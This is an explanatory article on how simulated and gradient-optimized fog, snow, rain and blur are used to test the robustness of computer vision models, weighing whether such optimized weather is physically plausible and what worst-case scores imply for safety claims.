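# Physical Plausibility of Optimized Fog, Snow, Rain and Blur in Robustness Tests

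## How fog, snow and blur are simulated and then optimized

Computer vision models, today almost always neural networks, take a camera image and output information about it, such as a label for the main object, boxes around cars and pedestrians, or an estimate of how each part of the scene is moving. Fog, snow, rain and blur make all of these tasks harder, and a model that helps drive a car will eventually have to handle them. A robustness test measures how much a model's accuracy drops when the image gets worse.

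Most of these tests use simulated weather, usually added to a clear photograph by computer, because suitable photographs of real weather are hard to collect. Testing a detector in 100 mm of rain per hour would require labelled photographs taken in exactly that rain, and Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) note in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* that no such collection exists. Matching pairs of clear and hazy photographs are nearly as scarce. For *O-HAZE*, Ancuti, Ancuti and colleagues (2018) made such pairs with professional haze machines on cloudy days with almost no wind, and needed more than eight weeks to photograph 45 outdoor scenes.

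A tester can choose the weather settings, such as how dense the fog is and where the flakes fall, at random or by searching for settings that make a model fail. The search usually uses the model's gradients, and its result is called optimized weather. Optimized weather reveals failures that random weather misses, but researchers disagree about whether those failures could happen outdoors, and therefore about what they mean for a claim that a system is safe. Much of the disagreement stems from how the images are built.

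### Fog as a formula

Fog changes the light from an object in two ways. Droplets scatter some of the object's light out of the line of sight, so less of it arrives at the camera. They also scatter daylight into the line of sight, which lays a pale veil over the object. Meteorologists call that added light airlight. The atmospheric scattering model puts both effects into one line, here in the notation of Lou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *SimHaze*:

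H = I·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

H is the brightness of a pixel in the foggy image and I is its brightness in the clear one, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A is the brightness of the fog itself. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, d is the distance to the object, and β is the scattering coefficient, which sets how quickly light is lost with distance. Transmission falls exponentially with distance because each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the light that enters it. At β = 0.1 per metre, the first metre removes about 9.5% of the light and the next removes about 9.5% of what remains.

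A value of β means little to most people, but it converts directly into visibility. Imagine a black object against the horizon. Its own brightness I is 0, so the camera records H = A(1 − t), while the sky behind it has brightness A. The contrast between them, as a fraction of the sky's brightness, is exactly t. The object disappears at the distance where t falls to the smallest contrast an observer can detect, which gives

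visibility = −ln(threshold) / β

Two thresholds are in common use, 2% and 5%. *Measurement of Visibility*, a chapter in the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) guide to instruments, traces the 2% threshold to Koschmieder's work of 1924. It gives a visibility of about 3.9/β. The WMO's own standard measure uses 5%, which gives about 3.0/β. *Meteorological Visibility*, a dictionary entry from IALA, the international body for marine navigation aids, links 2% to ideal laboratory conditions and 5% to practical observation. According to the UK Met Office's *How we measure visibility*, automatic sensors at weather stations also report the 5% distance, so 5% is the appropriate threshold for comparing a simulated fog with weather records. At β = 0.1 per metre, visibility is 39 metres with the 2% threshold and 30 metres with the 5% threshold.

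| β (per metre) | Visibility at 2% contrast | Visibility at 5% contrast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.003 | 1,304 m | 999 m |
| 0.01 | 391 m | 300 m |
| 0.02 | 196 m | 150 m |
| 0.06 | 65 m | 50 m |
| 0.1 | 39 m | 30 m |

Fog is officially defined as visibility below 1 km, so the thinnest fog has a β of about 0.003 per metre. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, treat a visibility of 150 metres as moderate fog. They expect only a mild haze that ordinary cameras can manage above 300 metres, and real difficulty below 50 metres.

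Now take one pixel through the formula. It sits on a dark car, with a clear-weather brightness of I = 0.20, in fog with A = 0.80 and β = 0.1 per metre. (The value of A is ordinary. Mohamed and Huang analysed more than 2,000 real daytime fog photographs from two collections, and the average fog brightness was about 0.64 in one and 0.86 in the other.)

- At 10 metres, t = exp(−1) = 0.37, so H = 0.20 × 0.37 + 0.80 × 0.63 = 0.58.
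- At 30 metres, t = exp(−3) = 0.05, so H = 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.77.

The dark car looks light grey at 10 metres and almost the colour of the fog at 30. The loss of contrast in its details matters more for a vision model. Suppose the car has a number plate with brightness 0.60, which is 0.40 brighter than the paint. Fog multiplies that gap by t, so it shrinks to 0.15 at 10 metres and 0.02 at 30. A gap of 0.02 is five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

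In this formula, once β and A are fixed for the whole scene, how much an object fades depends only on its distance. Two headlights at the same distance lose the same share of their contrast, so uniform fog cannot obscure only one of them.

Real fog departs from the formula in several ways. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), which applied the model to street scenes, acknowledges that uniform fog is a strong assumption and that a single value of A generally holds only by day. It still finds the resulting images good substitutes for real fog, provided the transmission map is accurate. The formula also leaves out the camera. *SynFog* (2024) adds a simulated lens, sensor and image processor, and the noise in its images grows as the fog thickens and contrast falls. Real fog looks grey because its droplets are large enough to scatter all visible wavelengths about equally,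 so Mohamed and Huang had to correct a blue tint that appeared when their program sampled A from a clear sky.

Distance is often the least reliable input, because a photograph does not record it. Software has to estimate d for every pixel, and a bad estimate produces bad fog. One method that Mohamed and Huang tried placed parts of the sky 40 to 50 metres away, which would leave the sky too clear in a simulation. A value of β can be related to physical fog only if the unit of distance is known. Lou and colleagues draw β at random between 0.6 and 1.8. If their distances were in metres, visibility would range from 5 metres down to less than 2, so they almost certainly use a different depth scale.

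### Snow, rain and blur

Programs draw snow as separate particles. *Distracting Downpour* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2023) scatters 3,000 of them through the three-dimensional scene in its standard snowfall. The program draws each particle as a small grey picture of a flake, taken from a library and turned to a random angle. It shrinks distant flakes, hides those behind nearer objects, and blends the others into the photograph, either by adding their brightness to the pixels or by mixing their colour with the background. Cruder programs ignore the scene's geometry and paste flakes directly onto the image.

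Rain needs a different treatment because a drop falls a long way while the shutter is open. The camera records a streak, and each pixel along it mixes light from the drop and the background in proportion to how long each was visible there. In *GTAV-NightRain*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2022) put the drop's share of the exposure below 4%, which is why a streak looks thin, bright and translucent. Most drops never form a visible streak. Tremblay and colleagues calculated that in rain of 50 mm per hour, only 1.24% of drops would cover more than one pixel for the camera they studied. They draw the large drops one by one and render the rest as a fog-like layer whose density depends on the rainfall rate. Specifying the rain in millimetres per hour is useful because someone can then look up whether such rain falls in a given place.

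Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights, which are zero or positive and add up to 1, form the blur's kernel. A three-pixel blur with equal weights turns a row of pixels with brightness 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 into 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, so the bright point spreads out and dims. A lens that is out of focus spreads each point over a disk. A moving camera or object smears each point along a path, which Schmalfuss and colleagues imitate by drawing many faint copies of a particle along its line of motion. These physical kernels take few numbers to describe. A disk needs only a radius, and a straight smear needs a length and a direction. If a program can choose every weight separately at every pixel, the result is still a weighted average, but it may not be one that any lens or movement would produce.

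### Drawing the weather by chance

The best-known benchmark of random weather is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 kinds of damage, including fog, snow, frost, defocus blur and motion blur, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories of object. Each kind of damage has five fixed severity levels, which makes 75 versions. The fog is a random cloud-like texture, generated separately for each image with the diamond-square algorithm. The texture does not depend on distance, so the fog has no β and no visibility in metres.

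The score compares a model's errors, added up over the five severities, with those of AlexNet, an older network. ResNet-50, a common model at the time, made 66% as many errors as AlexNet in fog and 78% as many in snow. Researchers still use the benchmark. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tests models on the original 15 corruptions and four extra ones, at all five severities.

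Hendrycks and Dietterich were explicit about what they were measuring. Write f for the model, x for an image, y for its correct label and c for a corruption. Their benchmark estimates

the average over c of P(f(c(x)) = y),

the chance that the model is right under a typical corruption. The literature on adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered on purpose to fool a model) asks instead for

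the minimum over small changes δ of P(f(x + δ) = y),

the chance that it is right under the worst change available. The two numbers can lie far apart for the same model. If one fog setting in a thousand causes an error, a test with random draws will report 99.9% accuracy, and a search that works will report a failure.

Although random weather is not tuned against the model, the average does not measure accuracy in real weather. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition, the probability of each corruption approximates how often it occurs in the world. However, the final score gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, and the severity levels are not based on weather records.

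### Searching for the weather that breaks the model

Optimized weather uses the same kind of renderer and changes who picks the settings. Let R(x, θ) be the image that the renderer produces from the clear photograph x with settings θ. For uniform haze, θ holds two numbers, A and β. For snow it may hold the position and brightness of every flake. The search begins from some ordinary settings θ₀ and may move each number by at most ε, the budget. All the images it can reach from x make up the perturbation set:

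S(x) = { R(x, θ) : every setting in θ lies within ε of its value in θ₀ }

Within that set, the search looks for the image that maximizes the model's loss:

maximize L(f(R(x, θ)), y) over all θ within the budget

The loss L measures how wrong the model is. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. For example, the loss is 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1.

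Trying every setting would take too long, so most searches follow the gradient. The program renders the image, runs the model and computes the loss. It then works backwards through the model and the renderer to find whether a small increase in each setting would raise or lower the loss. It moves every setting slightly in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any that exceeds the budget, and renders again. This is a white-box search because it needs access to the inside of the model. It also needs a renderer smooth enough to have gradients. *AdvHaze* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2021) starts its haze at A = 0.9 and β = 0.1 and takes ten steps of 0.01, so neither value can change by more than 0.1.

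*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) shows how similar optimized and random weather tests can be. Its fog uses the same diamond-square algorithm as ImageNet-C, but a search tunes the numbers that were previously random. For snow, the search tunes the intensity and direction of the flakes. In the paper's examples, the optimized flakes were fainter than the random ones, and the model still made confident errors. Optimized weather can therefore be harder for a model than random weather without being more severe.

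How much the search can do depends heavily on how many parameters it can tune. Suppose β can take a different value at each pixel instead of one value for the whole scene. An image of 224 by 224 pixels then has 50,176 values of β. For the dark car at 10 metres, with A = 0.80 and β between 0 and 0.2 per metre, the search can set each pixel to any brightness from 0.20 to 0.72, independently of its neighbours. Every pixel still obeys the scattering formula, but the formula no longer forces the whole image to resemble fog. Any resemblance has to come from further limits, such as requiring β to vary smoothly across the image. The case for or against a particular attack often depends more on these limits than on the optical model named in its title.

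### Four questions inside the word "realistic"

Papers on optimized weather regularly describe their images as realistic, and critics regularly deny it. They are often answering different questions.

1. Could this condition occur, and could a camera record it? This is physical plausibility, and optics and meteorology have to answer it.
2. How often does it occur where the system will operate? Only weather records or long periods of driving can tell.
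3. Does the picture look like real weather? That is a question for viewers.
4. Can people still name what the picture shows? Viewers can answer this too, but it is a separate task, and its usual name is recognizability.

An image can be physically plausible even when the object in it is unrecognizable. In the fog from the worked example, where visibility is 30 metres, a car could plausibly be 60 metres away. At that distance the transmission is exp(−6), or 0.0025, and the difference in brightness between the car's paint and its number plate shrinks to 0.001, a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. A model that misses the car has therefore not shown a defect that a better reading of the image could fix. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C to test methods for steering the internal representations of image models, leaves out severity level 5 because the damage often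 hides the object. Kang and colleagues likewise stop raising the budget once the images confuse people, or earlier if accuracy falls below 25% even for a model trained to resist the attack.

The reverse case is more troublesome for optimized weather. An image might show a car in light mist that thickens over one headlight and thins over the other, with soft edges. Anyone could recognize the car, and many viewers would accept the mist. As the formula showed, uniform fog cannot produce this image. Patchy fog could do so only if its density changed sharply within the width of a car, and in the right place. Viewers cannot tell from the image whether real fog ever varies this way.

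Viewers' impressions also poorly predict how a model will respond. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of foggy street scenes from two simulators, both built on the scattering model and matched for visibility. In 93% of 440 judgements, people found the same simulator's fog more realistic because of its colour and its handling of distant regions. Mohamed and Huang then gave both simulators the same depth estimates, trained detectors on each kind of fog, and tuned and tested them on real fog. Detectors trained on the fog with the more natural colour scored 0.272 and the others scored 0.279, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

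## The view that optimized weather is a sound stress test

Researchers who optimize weather mostly want to know how badly a model can fail within stated limits, not to forecast the conditions it will meet. They use a search because random trials are too slow at finding rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so the system would look the same as one that never fails. (Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion random trials without an error.) If a powerful search finds no failure, Carlini and colleagues take that as strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't cause one either.

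### What the tests are meant to do

In the usual adversarial test, a search can change every pixel of a photograph slightly, often by up to 4 brightness levels out of 255. Kang and colleagues found that a model's scores on different versions of this test rise and fall together, so testers learn little by adding more versions. They also argue that developers seldom know in advance which distortions a model will meet, and should therefore test it against kinds that nobody used in designing it, such as optimized fog and snow. In a 2023 revision with Maximilian Kaufmann as first author, they add that the worst real-world inputs are probably varied and that there is no reason to expect them to stay within a small pixel limit. They describe their fog as a simulation of "worst-case weather conditions".

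Schmalfuss and colleagues assess how well a program estimates motion when the weather is as unfavourable as it can be. They consider such weather a more realistic threat than tiny pixel changes, but they do not suggest that anyone would attack a car with snow, since manipulating the weather is "clearly impossible".

"Worst-case weather" can mean either the worst conditions that occur outdoors or the worst image that a particular renderer can produce within its budget. A search finds only the second, and much of the case for optimized weather depends on how close the two are.

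The approach is still in use. *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (2026) tunes the intensity, direction, blur and density of simulated rain to mislead models that connect images with text. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, search over written image-editing instructions instead. One AI model generates instructions to change the weather, background or material, an image editor applies them, and the search keeps those that bring the tested classifier closer to an error.

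Wang, Ba and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Worst Case Adversarial Weather Perturbations Robustness*, argue that published evaluations of weather defenses (training methods meant to make a model robust to weather) are too optimistic, for two reasons. Some evaluations use random weather, which is uninformative about the worst case. Others search for the worst case, but only among the images of a learned generator (a neural network trained to add weather to photographs), and the defense was trained on that same generator. If the generator produces only soft, round flakes, the model is trained on those flakes and tested on the hardest of them, so its score is little evidence of how it would handle streaks or clumps.

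Wang and colleagues propose testing every defense with the same physics simulators of rain and snow. They compared several defenses this way on two collections of street images and report that the bias appeared. Learned generators remain popular for training. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues found that training against a generator's worst images gave the strongest robustness on a set of traffic signs in snow and rain. They tested on the set's own snow and rain at several severities, so their scores measure accuracy at those severities but not in the worst case.

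### A guarantee that runs one way

The main attraction of a worst-case score is that it can serve as a lower bound. Let W be the share of test photographs on which the model is right for every image in the perturbation set. Now take any distribution of weather, as long as all of its images lie inside that set. Then

accuracy under that weather ≥ W

The model is right in any weather on the photographs that count towards W. On the others it is right some of the time or never, so they cannot reduce its overall accuracy below W. If W is 60%, the model keeps at least 60% accuracy in light mist, dense fog or any mixture of the two. The tester does not need to know how often each occurs, which helps when reliable weather records are hard to match to a camera's surroundings.

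The bound assumes that the photographs stay the same. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 photographs pass and that most of the 400 failures are scenes at dawn. If fog in the area forms mainly at dawn, accuracy in real fog could be far below 60%, even though every fog that occurs is in the set. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) similarly points out that an average such as "90% robust accuracy" gives no information about the images that are easiest to break.

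The inequality also cannot be read backwards. Let q be the chance that ordinary weather causes an error on a photograph that has at least one failing setting, averaged over those photographs. Then

accuracy in ordinary weather = 1 − (1 − W) × q

A search for the worst case estimates W and does not measure q. Four invented models show how much that matters.

| Model | Worst-case accuracy (W) | Chance of error on the other photographs (q) | Accuracy in ordinary weather |
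| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 1% | 99.6% |
| C | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| D | 0% | 90% | 10% |

Models C and D have the same worst-case score, but C is almost always right in ordinary weather and D is almost always wrong. C also does better in ordinary weather than A and B, whose worst-case scores are far higher. When W is zero, the inequality guarantees only that accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of every model. Published worst-case scores are often close to zero. For example, an ordinary ResNet-50 has 0.1% accuracy against the optimized snow of Kang and colleagues.

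A high score can also mislead, because the search may miss the worst image. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper limit on W, while the guarantee needs a lower limit. If the measured accuracy is 60%, then W is 60% or less, and a claim of "at least 60%" is supported only to the extent that the search would have found any other failures. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) applies this condition to worst-case testing in general. For fog and snow, Kang and colleagues wrote that they were "not confident" that their search came close to the worst case.

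A weak search can make a model look much more robust than it is. In the 2023 revision, DINOv2, a large vision model, had 15.3% accuracy under a standard search over small pixel changes and 0% under a stronger search with the same pixel limit. These tests changed pixels rather than weather, but fog does not make the search easier.

A tester can get around this with a mathematical proof that no image in the set changes the model's answer, called a certificate, or by using so few settings that nearly every combination of values can be tried. The haze that Gao and colleagues optimized has two settings, each free to move by 0.1 either way, so a grid in steps of 0.01 needs only 441 images per photograph. The model could still fail between grid points, though a tester can refine the grid to check. If each of 50,176 pixels has its own β, no computer could try every combination of even two values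 per pixel.

### Sets that are too large, and sets that miss real fog

Even if the search finds the worst image, the bound is only as useful as the set of images searched, and simple pixel limits define poor sets for weather. In the earlier worked example, fog raised a dark car's brightness from 0.20 to 0.77 at 30 metres, a change of 0.57. A limit of 4 levels out of 255 allows a change of only 0.016, so it excludes this fog. Raising the limit to 0.57 would allow the fog, but it would also allow every photograph to become a flat, mid-grey rectangle, because no brightness is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. A photograph of a cat and one of a lorry could then be changed into the same image, which no model could label correctly for both, so worst-case accuracy would collapse even for a perfect model.

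Weather renderers are an attempt to do better, by building a set that contains fog and little else. They can still let in too much. Imagine a model that withstands every uniform fog on 95% of photographs, but withstands every fog with a separate β at each pixel on only 5%. A test with the larger set reports 5%. That figure is correct, and it is a valid lower bound for uniform fog too, but it hides a guarantee of 95% that the tester could have had. (If the model had scored 95% on the larger set, the impossible fogs would have done no harm. They only spoil the test when the model fails on them.)

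The size of a perturbation set should depend partly on what the atmosphere can produce, but researchers often choose it on other grounds. Kang and colleagues, for instance, set their largest budget by what people can recognize and how far accuracy falls. That is sensible for telling strong models from weak ones, but it is unrelated to how dense or patchy fog can be. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which attacks classifiers of aerial images, calls its fog physically plausible because the fog starts as Perlin noise, a standard way to generate cloud-like textures. The fog's lack of depth matters less in aerial images than in street scenes, because the ground is nearly all at one distance from the camera. But the method gives no visibility in metres, and a cloud-like texture is weak evidence that real fog could take the exact shape the attack needs.

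A set can also be too small to cover real conditions. If β may range from 0.01 to 0.03 per metre, visibility runs from 300 metres down to 100. A worst-case accuracy of 95% on that set would be an achievement, but it would guarantee nothing at 50 metres, where Mohamed and Huang expect serious difficulty to begin. Density is easier to check than appearance. The fog in ImageNet-C ignores distance, and *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that the look of physically modelled fog also depends on the shape of the scene and the light. A set built from benchmark fog may therefore be both too large and too small, with thousands of unrealistic fogs and no good match for a real one.

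Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, turned this worry into something a tester can measure. Take a clear photograph x and a real photograph x̃ of the same scene after the change. The set passes if it contains some image x′ with

d(x′, x̃) < δ

where d is a distance between images, such as the mean squared difference of their pixels, and δ is a chosen tolerance. Wong and Kolter call this the necessary subset property. To check it, the tester searches for the settings that best reproduce the real photograph, instead of the settings that fool the model. Their own data included real photographs of rooms under different lighting. For fog, the test would need matched pairs like those that Ancuti and colleagues made with haze machines.

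Even after a pass, the lower bound covers only the images in the set and may not hold for a real photograph that closely matches one of them. Adversarial examples exist because models can change their answer over very small differences, so δ has to be smaller than the differences that matter to the model.

A check that takes less work compares the statistics of synthetic and real images. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count people in crowds, measures two image features for rain and two for snow, and keeps each level of its synthetic weather between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real photographs. This removes some implausible images, but it also excludes the most extreme tenth of real conditions at each end, which are the most useful ones for a stress test.

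The physics simulators that Wang and colleagues recommend should narrow the set in a more principled way. However, *Worsening Perception* (2021) notes that simulating the physics does not strongly guarantee a better reproduction of the effect on a perception system. A simulator can model the path of each drop correctly and still omit the spray from a lorry or the water on the lens.

### When an impossible failure might still be useful

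Defenders of optimized weather can accept that it is unrealistic and still value the test. Crash tests help to compare cars even though the wall does not resemble most accidents. Similarly, testing models on fog that never occurs might rank them correctly for real fog, or expose a fault that also causes errors there.

Carlini and colleagues make a strong version of this claim for small pixel changes. They grant that robustness to such changes does not imply robustness to more realistic threats, but hold that failure on them almost certainly implies failure against those threats. This is reasonable for real attackers, who usually have more options than the test allows. But weather has no goal, and it may never produce anything like the images the search found. There is also some evidence against the claim, since the motion-estimation methods that suffered most from pixel attacks were the more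 robust ones against Schmalfuss and colleagues' optimized snow.

To check a claim about ranking, someone has to score many models on both the artificial test and photographs of real weather, and see whether the scores agree. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) did this for unoptimized corruptions. They compared the scores of models that label every pixel of a street scene on the ImageNet-C corruptions, at severity 3, with the same models' scores on ACDC, a set of driving photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, the correlation with the real photographs was 0.759, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

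Results varied widely by weather type. Models' performance on synthetic snow correlated well with their performance on real snow (0.867), although the two look different to people. The correlation for fog was only 0.349, so synthetic fog accounts for only about 12% of the variation between models in real fog. Synthetic frost, a picture of ice crystals laid over the image, predicted performance in real fog better, with a correlation of 0.680. An unrealistic test can therefore rank models usefully, but people can't tell which tests will do so by looking at the images.

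One result from Agnihotri and colleagues favours stress tests: agreement with real conditions was slightly better when they used each model's worst score among the 15 corruptions instead of its average score. But the corruptions were fixed effects, and none was optimized against a model.

Optimized weather may not inherit these correlations, because optimization can change how models rank. Schmalfuss and colleagues found similar rankings with and without it, but Kang and colleagues (2023) found that it reversed the order of two ResNet-50 models. Their tests averaged results over eight distortions, of which only snow is weather. On the optimized versions, a model trained to resist pixel attacks scored 13.9% and an ordinary one scored 1.6%. On the unoptimized versions, they scored 43.2% and 55.2% respectively. A buyer would therefore choose a different model for ordinary conditions than for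 the worst case. Only tests on real weather could show which ranking to trust outdoors.

A failure on a single image is limited evidence of a weakness, because it might depend on an accidental arrangement of pixels. The evidence is stronger if the same change causes errors on other images. Song and colleagues report that an instruction found for one image often works on other images of the same class, and sometimes on other models. That points to a shared weakness, but the models could be sensitive to the way the image editor alters pictures rather than to weather. The search also includes changes of background and material, so a successful instruction need not involve weather at all.

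More convincing evidence would be a drop in a model's errors on photographs of real fog after training on optimized fog. Such training should help if optimized fog exposes a fault that matters outdoors. A fair test would compare this model with one given the same amount of training on random fog, since training on almost any fog may help.

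## The view that optimized weather is adversarial noise in the shape of weather

Critics of optimized weather see its images as ordinary adversarial examples made of snow or fog, and doubt that the weather itself causes the model's failures. A renderer can make each flake and patch of fog look realistic, but within those limits the search chooses every flake's position and brightness to raise one particular model's loss. Real flakes fall independently of the model, so their effects on its output mostly cancel, while optimized flakes all push the output in the same direction.

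### How much coordination can do

A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose a snowfall has n settings, one per flake, and each setting is the amount by which that flake is brighter or darker than average. In random snow, the settings are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the model's score for the correct label is linear in the settings and falls by one point for every unit that any flake brightens:

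drop in score = z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ

With 3,000 random flakes, bright and dark ones largely cancel, and the drop in score has a standard deviation of √3,000, or about 55 points. If a search sets every flake to exactly 1, the score falls by 3,000 points, which is 55 standard deviations. Each flake is still ordinary, since almost a third of random flakes are at least that far from average. The whole pattern is also no stronger than usual, because its length (the square root of the sum of the squared settings) is √3,000, the same as for a typical random snowfall.

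Whatever weight each flake has in the score, the best pattern of typical length √n moves the score by √n standard deviations. The last row of the table is the earlier example of fog with a separate β at each pixel.

| Settings (n) | Shift from the best pattern, in standard deviations | Chance that a random draw does at least as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.4 | 8% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.08% |
| 100 | 10 | about 1 in 10²³ |
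| 3,000 | 55 | less than 1 in 10⁶⁵⁰ |
| 50,176 | 224 | less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

Attacks often tune several numbers per flake. Schmalfuss and colleagues adjust each particle's colour, transparency, and position before and after it moves, for a total of eight numbers per particle and 24,000 in a standard snowfall. They try to make motion-estimation programs detect no movement in the scene. In their examples, the programs' estimates are often close to zero, even though the flakes are falling and their positions hardly differ from random ones. Falling snow adds movement to a scene, so the amount of snow is a poor explanation for these estimates.

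Confining the search to weather gives less protection than one might expect. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied a search that can combine only m randomly chosen directions, where a direction is one way of changing all the values in an image together. For a linear classifier with d input values, the smallest change that fools it is then about √(d/m) times as large as without the restriction. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a search with 3,000 directions would need a change only about 7 times the unrestricted minimum, while one with two directions would need about 270 times. Fawzi and colleagues found that their estimates also fitted deep networks well. However, weather does not change images in random directions, so these figures are only a rough guide to what a snow attack can do.

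### How far away the failure is

A failure seldom needs the shift of 55 standard deviations that the calculation makes look impossible, because the model makes an error as soon as its score drops past the decision threshold. If that threshold is three standard deviations away, random snow pushes the score past it about once in 740 draws. A tester who looked only at the most damaging pattern would wrongly conclude that chance could never cause the failure.

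A successful search over 3,000 settings therefore shows that the threshold is within 55 standard deviations, which gives almost no information about how likely the failure is. If the threshold is three standard deviations, random snow would cause an error fairly often; if it is six, about once in a billion draws; and if it is ten, never in practice. The search succeeds in all three cases. A search over two settings is much more informative, because its best pattern of typical length moves the score by only 1.4 standard deviations, so any failure it causes would also occur in at least 8% of random draws.

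A tester can learn more from a large search by shrinking the pattern until it only just causes an error. In the linear model, the length of that smallest pattern equals the distance to the threshold in standard deviations, so it gives the probability of failure directly. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this relation for random pixel noise:

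distance to the nearest error = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, μ is the model's error rate in that noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away from the original image. An image from CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, has 3,072 values, and a typical noisy version of it is 5.54 away from the original. An error rate of only 1% in random noise is therefore enough to put the nearest error more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy image.

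Ford and colleagues compared the distance predicted by the formula with the distance found by a search for several neural networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For most images, the two were close. In one example, a model misread 0.21% of the noisy versions of an image as a frog. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.081 from the image, and a search found one at 0.159.

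These experiments are good evidence that failures found by search and random failures can come from the same weakness. But they used pixel noise, and a model that is weak against noise may not be weak against fog. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet model on random noise. Its accuracy in such noise rose from 40.3% to 67.5%, averaged over five severities, but its accuracy in the benchmark's synthetic fog fell from 60.0% to 54.0%. If optimized fog is mostly noise, a model could learn to resist it and become less accurate in fog.

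### What the simple calculation leaves out

Assuming a linear model favours the defenders of optimized weather. In a linear model, every input beyond a flat boundary is a failure, so random sampling must also be able to reach any failure that a search can reach, at a rate the tester can calculate. A real network's boundary is curved, so its errors could lie in a thin pocket that a gradient search can find but random draws almost never hit. Fawzi and colleagues extend their result to curved boundaries only where the curvature is small. The linear assumption also exaggerates the effect of coordinating flakes, because once a flake has turned a pixel white, making the flake brighter changes nothing.

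The assumption that flakes vary independently matters even more, because real flakes vary together. If every pair of flakes has a correlation of 0.1, as might happen if they all brighten when the sun comes out, their effects cancel less and the standard deviation of the drop in score rises from 55 points to 950. Setting every flake to 1 still lowers the score by 3,000 points, but that is now only 3.2 standard deviations, and random snow lowers it by at least as much about once in 1,250 draws.

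Correlation has this effect only if the model is sensitive to changes the flakes share. If brightening half the flakes lowers the score and brightening the other half raises it, the effects of a shared change cancel, and the coordinated pattern stays more than 55 standard deviations away. The coordination argument is therefore strong against failures that need a fine pattern of light and dark, but weak against failures caused by a change across the whole image, such as a change in fog density.

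### Complaints about appearance, and a deeper problem

Published criticism has mostly concerned how the weather looks. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops*, object that earlier attacks with rain and haze "are not real rain or haze" and often look unnatural. They suggest that either the simulators were too simple or researchers put the strength of the attack ahead of realism.

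Their own experiments show the second problem. They trained a neural network to add drops of water to photographs, as if on a lens or window, and varied how strongly the training rewarded drops that fooled a classifier. As they increased that reward, attacks succeeded more often and the drops became less realistic. At the lowest setting, the generated images were 1.02 times as far from a set of real raindrop photographs as another real set was, and at the highest they were 1.18 times as far. This measure compares the average features of whole sets of images and how those features vary. It can detect drops of the wrong shape, but it is poorly suited to detecting realistic drops in places that help fool the classifier.

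Schmalfuss and colleagues reviewed eight earlier weather attacks and called the results often "only moderately convincing". Only the haze of Gao and colleagues took account of the scene's depth, and none of the eight kept the weather consistent from one video frame to the next. Gao and colleagues had noticed a related difficulty themselves. When their search could tune the haze freely at every pixel, the images were "usually noisy", so they smoothed the settings. (With only two settings for the whole scene, their attack rarely worked.)

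Better rendering addresses these complaints but not the argument about coordination. Schmalfuss and colleagues describe their optimized snow as indistinguishable from random snow to a human observer. If they are right, the optimized snow is still coordinated, but viewers cannot tell.

*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* gives the clearest example. It criticizes an earlier cloud attack on aerial images for "noticeable unnatural noise" and offers natural-looking fog instead. The method mixes a random cloud texture into the photograph, so fog makes up 60% of each pixel. Most of the tested models keep more than 90% of their normal accuracy in this fog. The search then changes the texture at each pixel by one brightness level out of 255, in whichever direction helps the attack, and repeats this 20 times. After that, the attack succeeds on 96.8% of the images that the model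 had labelled correctly in one collection and 99.96% in the other.

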